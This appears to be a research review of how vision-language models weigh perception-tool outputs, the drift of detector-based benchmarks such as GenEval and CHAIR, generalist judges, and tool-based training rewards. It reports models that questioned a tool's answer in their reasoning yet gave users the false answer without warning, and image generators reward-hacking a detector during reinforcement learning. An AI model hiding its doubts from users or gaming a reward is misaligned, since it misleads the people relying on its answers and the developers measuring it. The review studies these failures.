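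Errors by real tools misled the model less often. Liu and colleagues let the same model use Grounding DINO, a text reader, a segmentation model, a depth model and cropping tools on five collections of visual questions. In a sample of these calls, the tool's output was wrong in 309 cases where the model's answer had been right beforehand. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This figure is rough because a vision-language model judged the tool outputs, and two runs of the judging differed on 35% of cases. The rate may be lower than in the first experiment because many wrong outputs don't directly contradict the model's answer.

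Models are also more likely to repeat a tool's error when it is plausible. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the output of three tools that don't involve images: web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. The 14 models repeated a plausible false search result 68.0% of the time, but an unrelated one, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, only 12.6% of the time. When the models had answered correctly without the tool, plausible errors replaced their answers in 56.4% of cases for search, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for code. Four frontier models tested only on search, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, gave up 33% to 40% of their right answers.

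A perception tool's errors are often plausible too, such as reading "14B" as "148". But a model given a photograph has the image as evidence, whereas a model answering a factual question has only what it learned in training.

A model can follow text that contradicts what it sees in an image. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) examines models that operate websites using both a screenshot and a text description of the page. In one example, the model read "Reservations" correctly from the screenshot alone, but followed the altered text description when it had both. Even without tampering, the description listed at least one element with no valid counterpart in the screenshot on 37.4% of the screens.

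Generalist models can also use a tool's output well. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) cites work on historical German city directories in which models corrected OCR output. The models did better when they were also given the page image, getting fewer than 1% of characters wrong.

### How models weigh text against an image

Ignoring a correct tool and obeying a wrong one may have the same explanation. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small models a passage and an image that supported different answers. They also measured each model's preference with only the passage, only the image, and neither. A simple sum predicted the preference when the model had both:

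preference = β_T × (evidence from the text) + β_V × (evidence from the image) + (preference without either)

Each quantity is a log-odds, which is positive for one answer, negative for the other, and zero when both are equally likely. The weights β_T and β_V measure how much a model relies on each source (β here is not the catch rate). On new examples with both the text and the image degraded, the formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in preferences. A rule that followed whichever source the model was more confident about explained only 45% to 61%.

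This can be applied to a detector's report by counting "present" as positive and setting both weights to 1. In a hypothetical example, "not detected" contributes −4. For a missing aeroplane engine, the image might contribute −1 and the model's expectation that aeroplanes have engines +6. The total is +1, which gives a 73% probability of answering "present". For a visible dog in a park, the image might contribute +2 and expectation 0. The total is −2, which gives a probability of 12%. The same report would therefore usually fail to correct the error about the engine and would usually cause an error about the dog. Barua and colleagues did not test tool reports, so this is only a possible explanation.

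Other evidence supports the role of expectations. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) tested four open models on photographs accompanied by a document. When the document named the wrong answer, the models changed 34.8% to 71.4% of the answers they had got right with a correct document. The researchers also built matched pairs, such as a picture of a cat with text about a dog and a picture of a dog with text about a cat. In 28% to 41% of the pairs, the models named the same thing both times, so they were not consistently following either the picture or the text.

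*Words or Vision* (2025) describes a "blind faith in text" that is stronger in open models than in proprietary ones. Barua and colleagues attribute much of it to the text being stronger evidence. The models they tested relied less on a passage when some of its words were replaced with random ones, and less on an image when it was blurred. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with a detector, because a false "not detected" is worded exactly like a true one. To weigh the report properly, a model would need to know how often the detector is wrong on that kind of object.

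### What tools add to what the model can already do

Occasional harm from tools would be acceptable if they solved many problems that the model could not. In the experiment with real tools, Liu and colleagues asked the model for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. Of these calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the other 78.3% did not change whether the answer was right.

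They then trained a small classifier, ToolGate, to decide whether each proposed call should go ahead. It reads the text of the exchange so far but not the image. Trained on other collections of questions, it cut the calls from 2.73 to about 1 per question, while accuracy stayed about the same (70.8% before, 71.2% after). With the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, it removed 85% of the calls and accuracy again hardly changed. When they asked the 30-billion-parameter model itself whether a call was worthwhile, it made more than twice as many calls as before, and its accuracy fell to 60.0%.

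Three other studies used tools that crop, enlarge or otherwise process the image. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two models trained to write and run code while examining a picture. It compared each model with two alternatives: the same model instructed not to write code, and a similar model trained without tools on examples from the same source as DeepEyesV2's. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

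These percentages are higher because the no-tool side has two alternatives, and so two chances at every problem. But comparing each model directly with itself without tools supports the same conclusion. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it corrected 9.3% of answers and spoiled 9.4%. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%.

The researchers also edited the records of tool use before the models gave their final answers. On questions about real-world photographs, deleting the tool's result but keeping the call switched only 10% of DeepEyesV2's answers between right and wrong, while deleting the call but keeping the result switched 17%. DeepEyesV2 therefore seemed to depend more on having written a call than on the tool's result. Thyme depended slightly more on the result.

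*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), follows this kind of model through training. The researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B for correct answers on about 15,000 examples, with a crop-and-zoom tool available. At 21 points in training, they tested each model with and without the tool. They divided the total change in accuracy into the change without the tool and the change in the gap between the two tests. The change in the gap accounted for 30% of the total for the older model and 22% for the newer one, so most of the improvement also appeared in the tests without the tool.

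The improvement that did involve the tool came mostly from calls causing fewer errors on problems the models could solve without them. Over training, the calls became no better at fixing the problems that remained unsolved. Ma and colleagues examined 99 problems on which Qwen2.5-VL called the tool and still failed at the end of training. The model had cropped the wrong place in 52 of them. In another 37, the crop contained enough evidence, but the model still answered wrongly.

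In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives accuracy on V\*, a test about small details in high-resolution pictures, and on POPE, the test of object presence described earlier:

| Training | V\* | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 69.1% | 87.2% |
| Reasoning in text only | 85.3% | – |
| Always zooming in (DeepEyes) | 87.4% | 86.0% |
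| Choosing whether to zoom (AutoTool) | 90.1% | 88.9% |

Training without a tool accounts for 16 of the 21 points that AutoTool gained on V\*. Always zooming in lowered accuracy on POPE, where the objects are larger and a crop can remove useful context. To discourage needless zooming, training penalized AutoTool when it zoomed in and still answered wrongly. Even without the penalty, a version free to choose whether to zoom towards the end of training reached 89.5% on V\*, so that freedom probably mattered more than the penalty.

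Because a crop gives the same model a closer view, while a detector gives a second judgment, these three studies provide little evidence about whether a detector can catch the model's errors. They do show that a recorded tool call is not evidence that the tool determined the answer or that any check took place.

### Calling tools only when models disagree

A system can save effort by using tools only where there is a sign of trouble. *DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement among models as that sign. Three small vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL, MiniCPM-o and Ovis2) answer a question and give their reasons. A language model looks for points on which they differ and chooses tools to settle them. For example, if only one of the three mentions a cat, the language model uses Grounding DINO to check for one.

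Each model then receives a score for the share of tool outputs it agrees with. The models see the tools' findings, discuss the question, and revise their answers. Their instructions are to assume that the tool is right if it contradicts a model. Finally, another model picks the best revised answer.

DART scored 68.9% on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need both vision and general knowledge, compared with 65.5% when the same three models debated without tools and a judge chose the answer. The gains were smaller on two other tests (2.4 and 1.2 points). But agreement with the tools was a poor guide to whether an answer was right, and it was less well calibrated than the models' own stated confidence.

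The design relies on the models seldom making the same mistake, because no tool is triggered when all three share a mistake. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of yes/no claims. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.1% of claims, and disagreement exposes 99% of each model's errors. If half of each model's errors are common to all three, disagreement exposes at most half of them, and the system can't catch more than that however accurate the tool is.

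Sivakumaran and colleagues found an average of 1.32 disagreements per question among the three different models, and 0.49 among three copies of one model. This shows that mixing models helps, but not how often all of them agree on a wrong answer. Other studies suggest that models often share errors. In the clicking experiment by Shi and colleagues, 39% of GPT-6.1's misses produced no disagreement with a cheaper model, so they would not have triggered a tool. Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes.

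Images with missing parts are a particularly hard case because all the models have probably learned the same expectations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus were each wrong on more than half of the edited images. Even if their errors were independent, all three would report the missing part as visible on about 15% of the images. Running the tools on a random sample of the claims that the models agree on would reveal some of these shared errors.

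### Who should decide

Letting the generalist decide makes the check less independent, since the tool's objection counts only if the generalist accepts it. The errors most likely to survive are those the generalist is most confident about. When the generalist is wrong 5% of the time, the tool in the earlier worked example raises 2.4 false alarms for every error it catches, so the generalist's decisions improve accuracy only if it accepts correct objections more than 2.4 times as often as false ones. At an error rate of 1%, the ratio must exceed 12.

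The experiments suggest a much lower ratio, about 1.6. The models accepted about 22% of correct reports about missing parts when they received them before answering, and Qwen3-VL-30B accepted about 14% of wrong tool outputs. At these rates, a generalist that makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims would correct 9 of them and change 13 right answers to wrong ones. That is far better than following the tool every time, but slightly worse than not using it. The two rates come from different models and tasks, so this is only an illustration.

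The generalist's final answer may also hide the disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes questioned a tool's output in their reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, but then gave the user the false one without a warning. Instructions to verify tool output reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. A system can preserve the evidence by storing the tool's output separately, where the generalist can't change it.

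A fixed rule, such as withholding every claim that the tool rejects, keeps the check independent because the model cannot override it, but the rule treats good and bad objections alike. Basavaraj and Chandel tried a rule that compares a model's answers with and without the accompanying document. It raised accuracy when documents were misleading but left more questions unanswered. Falling back on the answer from the image alone failed when the image was heavily degraded. A rule therefore needs an up-to-date measure of when each source is reliable. ToolGate is also an external rule, but a developer who used it to save computation might block tool calls that would have exposed an error.

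A second model can look at the image again and weigh the tool's output against the first model's answer. It is independent only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's, and it loses some of that independence if it sees the first model's answer before judging. Sivakumaran and colleagues tried four models for the final decision in DART, but each had also served as one of the three answering models or as a tool. They chose Ovis2, which was therefore judging a set that included its own answer. Its choices were right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a majority vote.

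None of these experiments asked people to settle the disagreements. A person doesn't share a model's training, and can easily see whether a box contains a dog or whether an aeroplane has its engines. But in the study by Recchia and colleagues, people who checked GPT-4's answers to specialist questions were no more accurate than GPT-4. A reviewer who answers the question from the picture before seeing the tool's or the model's answer at least can't defer to either. This is practical for a picture of a van or a dog, but not for a medical scan that the reviewer can't read.

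## Audits of detector-based scoring as image generators improved

GenEval, the detector-based test of image generators, has used the same tools since 2023, while the generators have improved a great deal. People have labelled images from both old and new generators, so comparing their labels with GenEval's scores gives the most direct evidence of how well a fixed checker works as the models it checks improve.

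### How GenEval scores an image

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, built the test from 553 short prompts of six kinds:

| Task | Prompts | Example | The image passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | a backpack | the detector finds it |
| Two objects | 99 | a baseball bat and a fork | the detector finds both |
| Counting | 80 | three apples | the detector finds exactly three |
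| Colour | 94 | a black teddy bear | the object is found and its colour matches |
| Position | 100 | a toothbrush below a pizza | both are found and their boxes are in the right order |
| Two colours | 100 | an orange donut and a yellow stop sign | both are found and both colours match |

The detector, Mask2Former, was trained on COCO photographs, and the prompts name only COCO's 80 kinds of object. It keeps boxes that score above 0.3, except in the counting task, where Ghosh and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9 because it tended to return too many low-scoring boxes.

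To check colour, the program crops the object, paints the background grey and passes the crop to CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image. CLIP picks the best match from a list of colours. To check position, the program compares the centres of the two objects' bounding boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. The final score is the average of the six task scores.

To validate GenEval, people labelled 1,200 images, with 400 each from the generators Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL and 400 retrieved from a large collection of web images. GenEval's judgments matched people's on 83% of images, while two people agreed with each other on 88%. On images where all annotators agreed, GenEval's match rate was 91%. Its known weaknesses already included overlapping objects of the same kind, objects with holes, and clip art.

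Generators' best scores at the time were still only 15% on the position task and 35% on the two-colour task, so most of the images the judge evaluated on hard prompts were wrong.

### The 2025 audit

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had people judge GenEval images from eight generators released since 2022. Six of the generators also produced a second set from longer, rewritten prompts, which developers now commonly use to get better results, making 14 sets of 553 images. The study collected three judgments per image, 23,226 in total, and used the majority judgment for each.

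| Generator | People | GenEval | Gap | People, rewritten prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | Gap, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
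| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

The gap, which is the human score minus GenEval's before rounding, went from slightly negative to 17.7 points, in a field where papers often report improvements of two or three points. People ranked Gemini first, but GenEval ranked it third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. With rewritten prompts, people accepted about 95% or more of the images from each of the last four generators in the table, so the test had almost nothing left to measure, although GenEval's scores of 80 to 87 still seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

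Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to newer generators producing images that look less like the COCO photographs the detector was trained on. COCO's dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a dining table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a score of 0.91, but it labelled one drawn by Bagel a bench, with a score of 0.86, and GenEval failed the image. In another of Bagel's images, a toothbrush floats above a bus, as the prompt specified. The detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, perhaps because COCO shows toothbrushes in bathrooms and hands, and birds in the sky.

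Their third example comes from a fault in the position rule, not from the look of the image. If a suitcase is under a table, the two boxes overlap heavily, so the rule will probably reject a correct picture. The rule has had this fault since 2023, but it had little effect at first because generators rarely got positions right. As generators improved, they produced more correct pictures for the rule to reject.

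### How the gap can grow when the tools have not got worse

Let h be the share of images that people accept, with the false alarm rate α and the catch rate β now applied to whole images. Then

GenEval score = h(1 − α) + (1 − h)(1 − β)

Suppose α is always 0.20 and β always 0.81. Of 100 images by Stable Diffusion 2.1, 42.5 are correct and 57.5 are wrong. GenEval rejects 8.5 of the correct ones and accepts 10.9 of the wrong ones. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, and the score is about 2 points too high. Of 100 images by Gemini, 93.1 are correct and only 6.9 are wrong. GenEval rejects 18.6 of the correct ones and accepts 1.3 of the wrong ones, so the score is about 17 points too low.

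On these assumptions, the tools did not become less accurate. GenEval would agree with people on 80% to 81% of images for both generators, close to the 83% measured at release. The gap between average scores therefore does not show how accurate individual verdicts were, since their accuracy could stay about the same while the gap grew from small in 2023 to large in 2025.

Two adjustable rates can always be made to fit two generators, so the real test is the other six. The table shows what these rates predict, along with a second pair, 0.13 and 0.86, chosen to fit Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Qwen-Image instead:

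| Generator | Actual GenEval score | Predicted, α = 0.20, β = 0.81 | Predicted, α = 0.13, β = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 66.0 | 70.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 75.4 | 81.5 |
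| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 75.8 | 82.0 |

The first pair also fits Stable Diffusion XL and Flux, but Bagel and Qwen-Image scored about 6 points higher than it predicts. With 553 images, chance would typically move a score by less than 2 points. The second pair's predictions are within 2 points for six of the eight generators, from 2022 to 2025. Flux and Gemini scored 4.5 and 6.6 points lower than predicted. Both also scored lower than predicted with rewritten prompts.

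So no single pair of rates fits every generator, and the order of the scores confirms this. If the rates were constant and β exceeded α, a generator with more correct images would always score higher, but GenEval scored Bagel above Gemini, which had more correct images. The counts also bound the false alarm rate without any assumption about β. Out of 100 Gemini images, GenEval accepted 17.7 fewer than people did, so it must have rejected at least 19% of the correct ones. Out of 100 images from Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, it rejected 12.8, so the share of correct ones it rejected was at most 13.5%.

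So the look of the images probably does matter, but it seems to depend more on the generator than on the year. By the second pair of rates, about 11 of Gemini's 17.7 points would have appeared even if the tools' reliability hadn't changed, because so few of its images were wrong. The rest would need another explanation, such as the one Kamath and colleagues give. The dining table and the toothbrush both came from Bagel, whose overall score needs no such explanation. *DynEval* (2026) also reports that GenEval's detector often misses clearly visible objects in both real and generated images, so unfamiliar-looking images can't be the only problem.

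Separating the causes would require cross-tabulating the human label and GenEval's result for every image, by generator and by task. If images are getting harder for the detector, α should rise from older to newer generators within each task. If generators are only making fewer mistakes, α and β should stay level. The breakdown by task is needed because α could also rise overall when generators become good at tasks on which GenEval is unreliable. Kamath and colleagues collected the human labels but report only totals for GenEval.

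In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) released data of this kind for counting, with human labels for 6,240 images and the verdicts of several judges. Their two main generators are both recent, so measuring a change over time would require adding images from older ones.

### Checking the rejections

A later audit does give individual verdicts by task, though only for images that GenEval rejected. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, describe a system that redraws or edits an image until a set of perception tools accepts it. They ran it on GenEval's prompts and had GPT-5.5 examine all 227 images that GenEval marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them, or 84%, to be correct. The task scores imply four images per prompt, or 2,212 in all, which gives these rates:

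| Task | Images | Rejected by GenEval | Rejected but correct, according to GPT-5.5 | Share of all images wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 320 | 3 | 3 | 1% |
| Two objects | 396 | 16 | 16 | 4% |
| Colour | 376 | 41 | 29 | 8% |
| Position | 400 | 36 | 32 | 8% |
| Counting | 320 | 41 | 35 | 11% |
| Two colours | 400 | 90 | 75 | 19% |

The 84% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false alarm rate. At constant rates of 0.20 and 0.81, this share would rise from 15% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 77% for Gemini. The false alarm rate is about 9% if nearly all the accepted images were correct, and somewhat higher if not. Nobody audited the accepted images, so β remains unknown.

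The 9% rate is lower than both constant rates above. One reason may be that EPIC's tools include a detector, SAM 3, so the images it keeps are likely to be easy for detectors. The auditor, GPT-5.5, is also a generalist model rather than a person. If it was too lenient, for example by accepting a pink apple as red, the true rate is even lower.

The large differences between tasks suggest that the mix of correct images affects α. GenEval almost never rejected a correct picture of one object, but it wrongly rejected nearly a fifth of the pictures with two coloured objects. In 2023, generators mostly failed that task, so few of the correct images came from it.

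### The same problem in scoring descriptions

CHAIR, a standard script for counting hallucinations in written descriptions, uses no perception tool, but like GenEval it stayed the same while the models changed. It searches a description for words on a fixed list of COCO objects and counts a hallucination when people have not marked the named object in the photograph.

Wang and Lai looked for cases where the word CHAIR matched did not name an object. They found 9 among the 431 hallucinations CHAIR counted for LLaVA-1.5-7B (2%), and 127 among the 440 it counted for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B (29%). In 80 of the 127, the model had used "orange" as a colour and CHAIR had counted a fruit. Most of the others were verb forms, such as "seated", which CHAIR reduced to "seat" and counted as a chair.

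Longer descriptions explain part of the increase in miscounts. LLaVA's descriptions average 92 words and Qwen's 318, so the script has about 3.5 times as many words to misread. But miscounts rose 14-fold, so the rate per word rose about fourfold. The script is less accurate on Qwen's descriptions because the newer model writes more about colours and postures, and the script can't handle that vocabulary.

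The miscounts matter even more when a model makes few real mistakes. After Wang and Lai applied their strictest self-check to Qwen's descriptions, CHAIR still counted 137 hallucinations, but 123 of them were miscounts of this kind.

Removing these miscounts from the original descriptions leaves 313 hallucinations, but that figure is probably still too high. Claude Opus 5.5 examined each case twice and judged the object absent both times in only 58. In 114 cases it found that the word meant something else, such as the "vessel" in "vessel sink", which CHAIR counts as a boat. In another 33, the object was in the photograph but human annotators had missed it. Wang and Lai did not run this check on LLaVA's descriptions, so the corrected totals for the two models can't be compared.

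### Replacing the detector with small questions to a generalist

Kamath and colleagues replaced GenEval with a harder test, GenEval 2, and a new scoring method, Soft-TIFA. Each of the 800 new prompts contains three to ten elements, which can be objects, attributes, counts or relations. Soft-TIFA queries a vision-language model with one short question per element and records the probability the model gives to the right answer.

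The prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" comes with seven questions, such as "How many cows are in the image?" and "What color are the bicycles?" Flux got both counts wrong in one image. The model answering the questions gave the correct answers a probability of almost zero for the two counting questions and 0.99 for the other five. The ordinary average is 0.71, which estimates the share of elements that are right. The geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of the seven probabilities, is 0.01, which estimates whether the whole image is right.

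When Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, answered the narrower questions, the geometric mean ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time (its AUROC). The AUROC was 92.4% when the same model answered a single question about the whole prompt, and 91.2% when GPT-4o, a stronger model, answered that single question.

Using a general-purpose vision-language model as the judge does not prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with three versions of Qwen's model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With the single question, each version did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. This decline was in AUROC, which does not depend on how many images are wrong, so it can't come from the arithmetic that explains much of GenEval's gap. Either the newer images were less like those the judge was trained on, or their remaining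 mistakes were harder to detect. Soft-TIFA declined less, but they warn that it may drift too.

A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the scores are at the right level. On whole images, people gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 2.5, while Soft-TIFA gave it 5.2. For Gemini, the best generator, the scores were 31.0 and 44.6, so Soft-TIFA's was almost 14 points too high. The geometric mean probably contributes to this gap. If nine elements score 0.99 and the tenth scores 0.01, the image scores 0.63 even though it is wrong. With three elements, one such failure lowers the score to 0.21. Generators that get long prompts nearly right therefore get substantial scores for images that people reject.

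Soft-TIFA was much closer to people on single elements, scoring Gemini at 82.8 where people gave 84.4. Verbs such as "chasing" were an exception. People accepted 65.0% of them, averaged over Flux, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, while Soft-TIFA gave them 31.4%.

### Blind spots of generalist judges

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. They took generated images that matched their prompts and edited a mistake into each, such as a misspelt sign or a shadow pointing towards the light. People checked that each mistake was subtle but clear enough to deserve a lower score.

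When the judges scored one image at a time, 32% to 56% of the mistakes left the score unchanged, depending on the judge and the instructions. When they saw the original and the edited image side by side, they failed to prefer the original in 18% to 36% of cases. More reasoning did not reliably help. Sometimes a judge described the mistake in its explanation and still gave the same score.

These figures probably overstate how often such judges miss ordinary errors, because Khan and colleagues discarded obvious mistakes. They also didn't test questions like Soft-TIFA's. In the closest test, the judge scored several aspects of the image separately, which lowered the miss rate from 46–56% to a still high 32–48%. That drop is consistent with the advantage of small questions. Khan and colleagues didn't run a detector on the same images, so the study doesn't show whether one would have caught the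 errors the judges missed.

*GenOlympiad* (2026) reports more favourable results. Its generalist judge agreed with the majority of three people on 95.3% of 365 questions about generated images. On 117 questions that required specific evidence, however, agreement was 68.4% when the judge answered directly and 91.5% when an added step grounded its answer in evidence. Three different judges agreed with one another on more than 96% of the questions, slightly more often than the benchmark's judge agreed with people, so they may share some mistakes.

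Counting remains difficult. Li and colleagues asked judges to count objects including chairs, traffic lights, drawers and clover leaflets. GPT-5.5 matched the human count only 60% of the time on clover pictures that people could count. A detector did well on regular shapes if it had labelled examples or a tuned threshold, but failed on images that people had rejected as uncountable.

Every judge configuration that Li and colleagues tested also understated the difference between the two main generators, by 7.5 to 25 points. Some shrinkage is unavoidable because a judge with constant error rates reports the true difference multiplied by β − α, which is 0.61 when β is 0.81 and α is 0.20. When they added a third generator, Z-Image, all four configurations they tried ranked it and FLUX.2-dev in the wrong order. Constant error rates can't reverse a ranking, so these generalist judges' error rates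 must have differed between the generators, as with Bagel and Gemini.

### Keeping the tools but limiting their authority

A newer detector can still be a competitive judge. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests whether generators follow prompts containing negations, such as a request for a picture without a certain object. Its detector-based judge has 1.24 billion parameters, and on 600 human-labeled images it agreed with people about as well as generalist judges with 8 to 38 billion. It needed 6.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 17 to 73 for the generalist judges.

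EPIC, by comparison, uses the judge's verdicts to decide what to do next. It turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements. SAM 3 finds and counts objects, a depth model checks which objects are in front of others, and an image–text matching model checks attributes. Qwen3-VL-32B, a generalist model, judges only actions and visible text. If a requirement fails, EPIC edits the image or generates a new one, up to 32 images.

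Mun and colleagues then let Qwen3-VL-32B judge every requirement in place of the tools. These are the results on GenEval 2, scored with Soft-TIFA:

| | One attempt | Generalist as checker | Tools as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image score | 34.2 | 63.7 | 71.5 |
| Counts | 57.6 | 78.0 | 85.0 |
| Positions | 75.1 | 79.8 | 81.1 |
| Attributes | 88.9 | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| Images drawn or edited per prompt | 1 | 5.8 | 13.6 |

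The tools' largest advantage was in counting, and the generalist was slightly better on attributes. But the generalist accepted images much sooner, so some of the tools' advantage may come from the extra attempts. Extra attempts alone are not enough, since a version with the same tools but randomly chosen repairs used 16.5 images per prompt and scored only 65.9.

The tools succeeded even though they often rejected requirements that had been met. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged a sample of their decisions, 92% of the requirements the tools had confirmed were met, but the tools had confirmed only 62% of those that were met. That many false alarms would ruin a benchmark's scores, but in EPIC a false alarm mainly wastes an attempt, so a strict checker can be useful if its approvals are reliable. The tools' advantage may also be limited to prompts that suit them. On 600 more natural prompts, EPIC scored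 83.3%, compared with 85.2% and 85.8% for two systems that rely more on generalist feedback, though neither difference was statistically significant.

EPIC also lets the generalist overrule the tools and accept an image, but only if every remaining objection concerns an attribute, the overall scene, or whether one thing is in or on another. Each objection must have persisted for at least two rounds, and the generalist must judge that the image meets every disputed requirement. It can never overrule the tools on counts, forbidden objects, or whether one thing is left of, right of, in front of or behind another. The rule fits their relative performance, since the generalist did slightly better than the tools on attributes and much worse on counts. Mun and colleagues did not report results without the override, so its effect is unknown.

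## Training experiments: tools as rewards, and generalists as teachers of tools

In EPIC, a false alarm wastes an attempt but does not change the generator. When developers train a model on a tool's verdicts, each mistaken verdict affects what the model produces next.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning. A model produces many answers, gets a numerical score (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which an image generator draws 16 images for one prompt. Each image's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

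Suppose a group has four images, and a detector scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the presence of a van. The advantages are +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the others. Now suppose all four contain a van and score 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90. The advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Once a generator reliably draws vans, it keeps learning from anything else that affects the detector's score, such as a larger van or a plainer background. It learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal.

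Using a tool as a training reward demands more of it than using it to check finished answers. Training can change the share of correct images among those the tool accepts, whereas redrawing until it accepts one does not. Suppose 60% of a generator's images are right and accepted, 39% are wrong and rejected, and 1% are wrong but accepted. The tool would look excellent in an audit before training, because it catches 97.5% of the wrong images and 98.4% of the images it accepts are right. But if the accepted mistakes score slightly higher than the correct images, so that they grow 5% faster with each round of training, they become as common as the correct images after 84 rounds.

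### An image generator trained on Grounding DINO

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both reads and draws images, for about 3,000 steps. They used several rewards separately:

- Grounding DINO's check that the requested objects are in the picture
- HPS, a network that predicts which images people will like
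- a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- Grounding DINO and HPS together

With the Grounding DINO reward, the detector's score rose steadily, but HPS and two other automatic measures, one of beauty and one of image quality, clearly fell. The scenes became simpler and centred on the requested objects. With HPS as the reward, the pictures became vivid and oversaturated and matched their prompts less well. The scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The mixed reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images still looked unrealistic.

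Under every reward, the trained models drew distorted objects, such as impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To see whether the rewards penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair showing an undistorted and a distorted image for the same prompt. Grounding DINO scored the undistorted image higher in 46 pairs, the distorted one higher in 13, and both the same in the other 143.

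The detector usually gave the distorted and undistorted images the same score. When the scores differed, the undistorted image scored higher 78% of the time. A distorted handbag to the left of a toaster still yields two boxes in the right order, so training on the detector's score does not discourage the distortion. HPS never gave a tie, but it did little better than chance, with 108 right and 94 wrong.

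To fill this gap, the researchers built an artifact reward. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small generalist model, whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts, and used the probability it assigned to "no" as the reward. An automatic procedure repeatedly reworded the question and kept the versions that best separated about 200 labelled images. The artifact reward was right on 161 of the 202 pairs, tied on 2 and wrong on 39. Tuning the question on similar images may have inflated this result.

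They then trained Janus-Pro again with the artifact reward added. The table gives results on WISE, a test whose prompts require general knowledge (one asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, meaning mooncakes). GPT-4o rates the images. The overall score is 70% consistency with the prompt, 20% realism and 10% beauty, shown here out of 100 for a version of Janus-Pro with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion:

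| Reward | Small model, overall | Small model, realism | Large model, overall | Large model, realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 27.8 | 35.5 | 46.9 | 54.7 |
| Detector | 32.9 | 41.0 | 46.9 | 51.7 |
| Detector and artifact reward | 38.2 | 55.5 | 49.4 | 63.0 |
| HPS | 35.9 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
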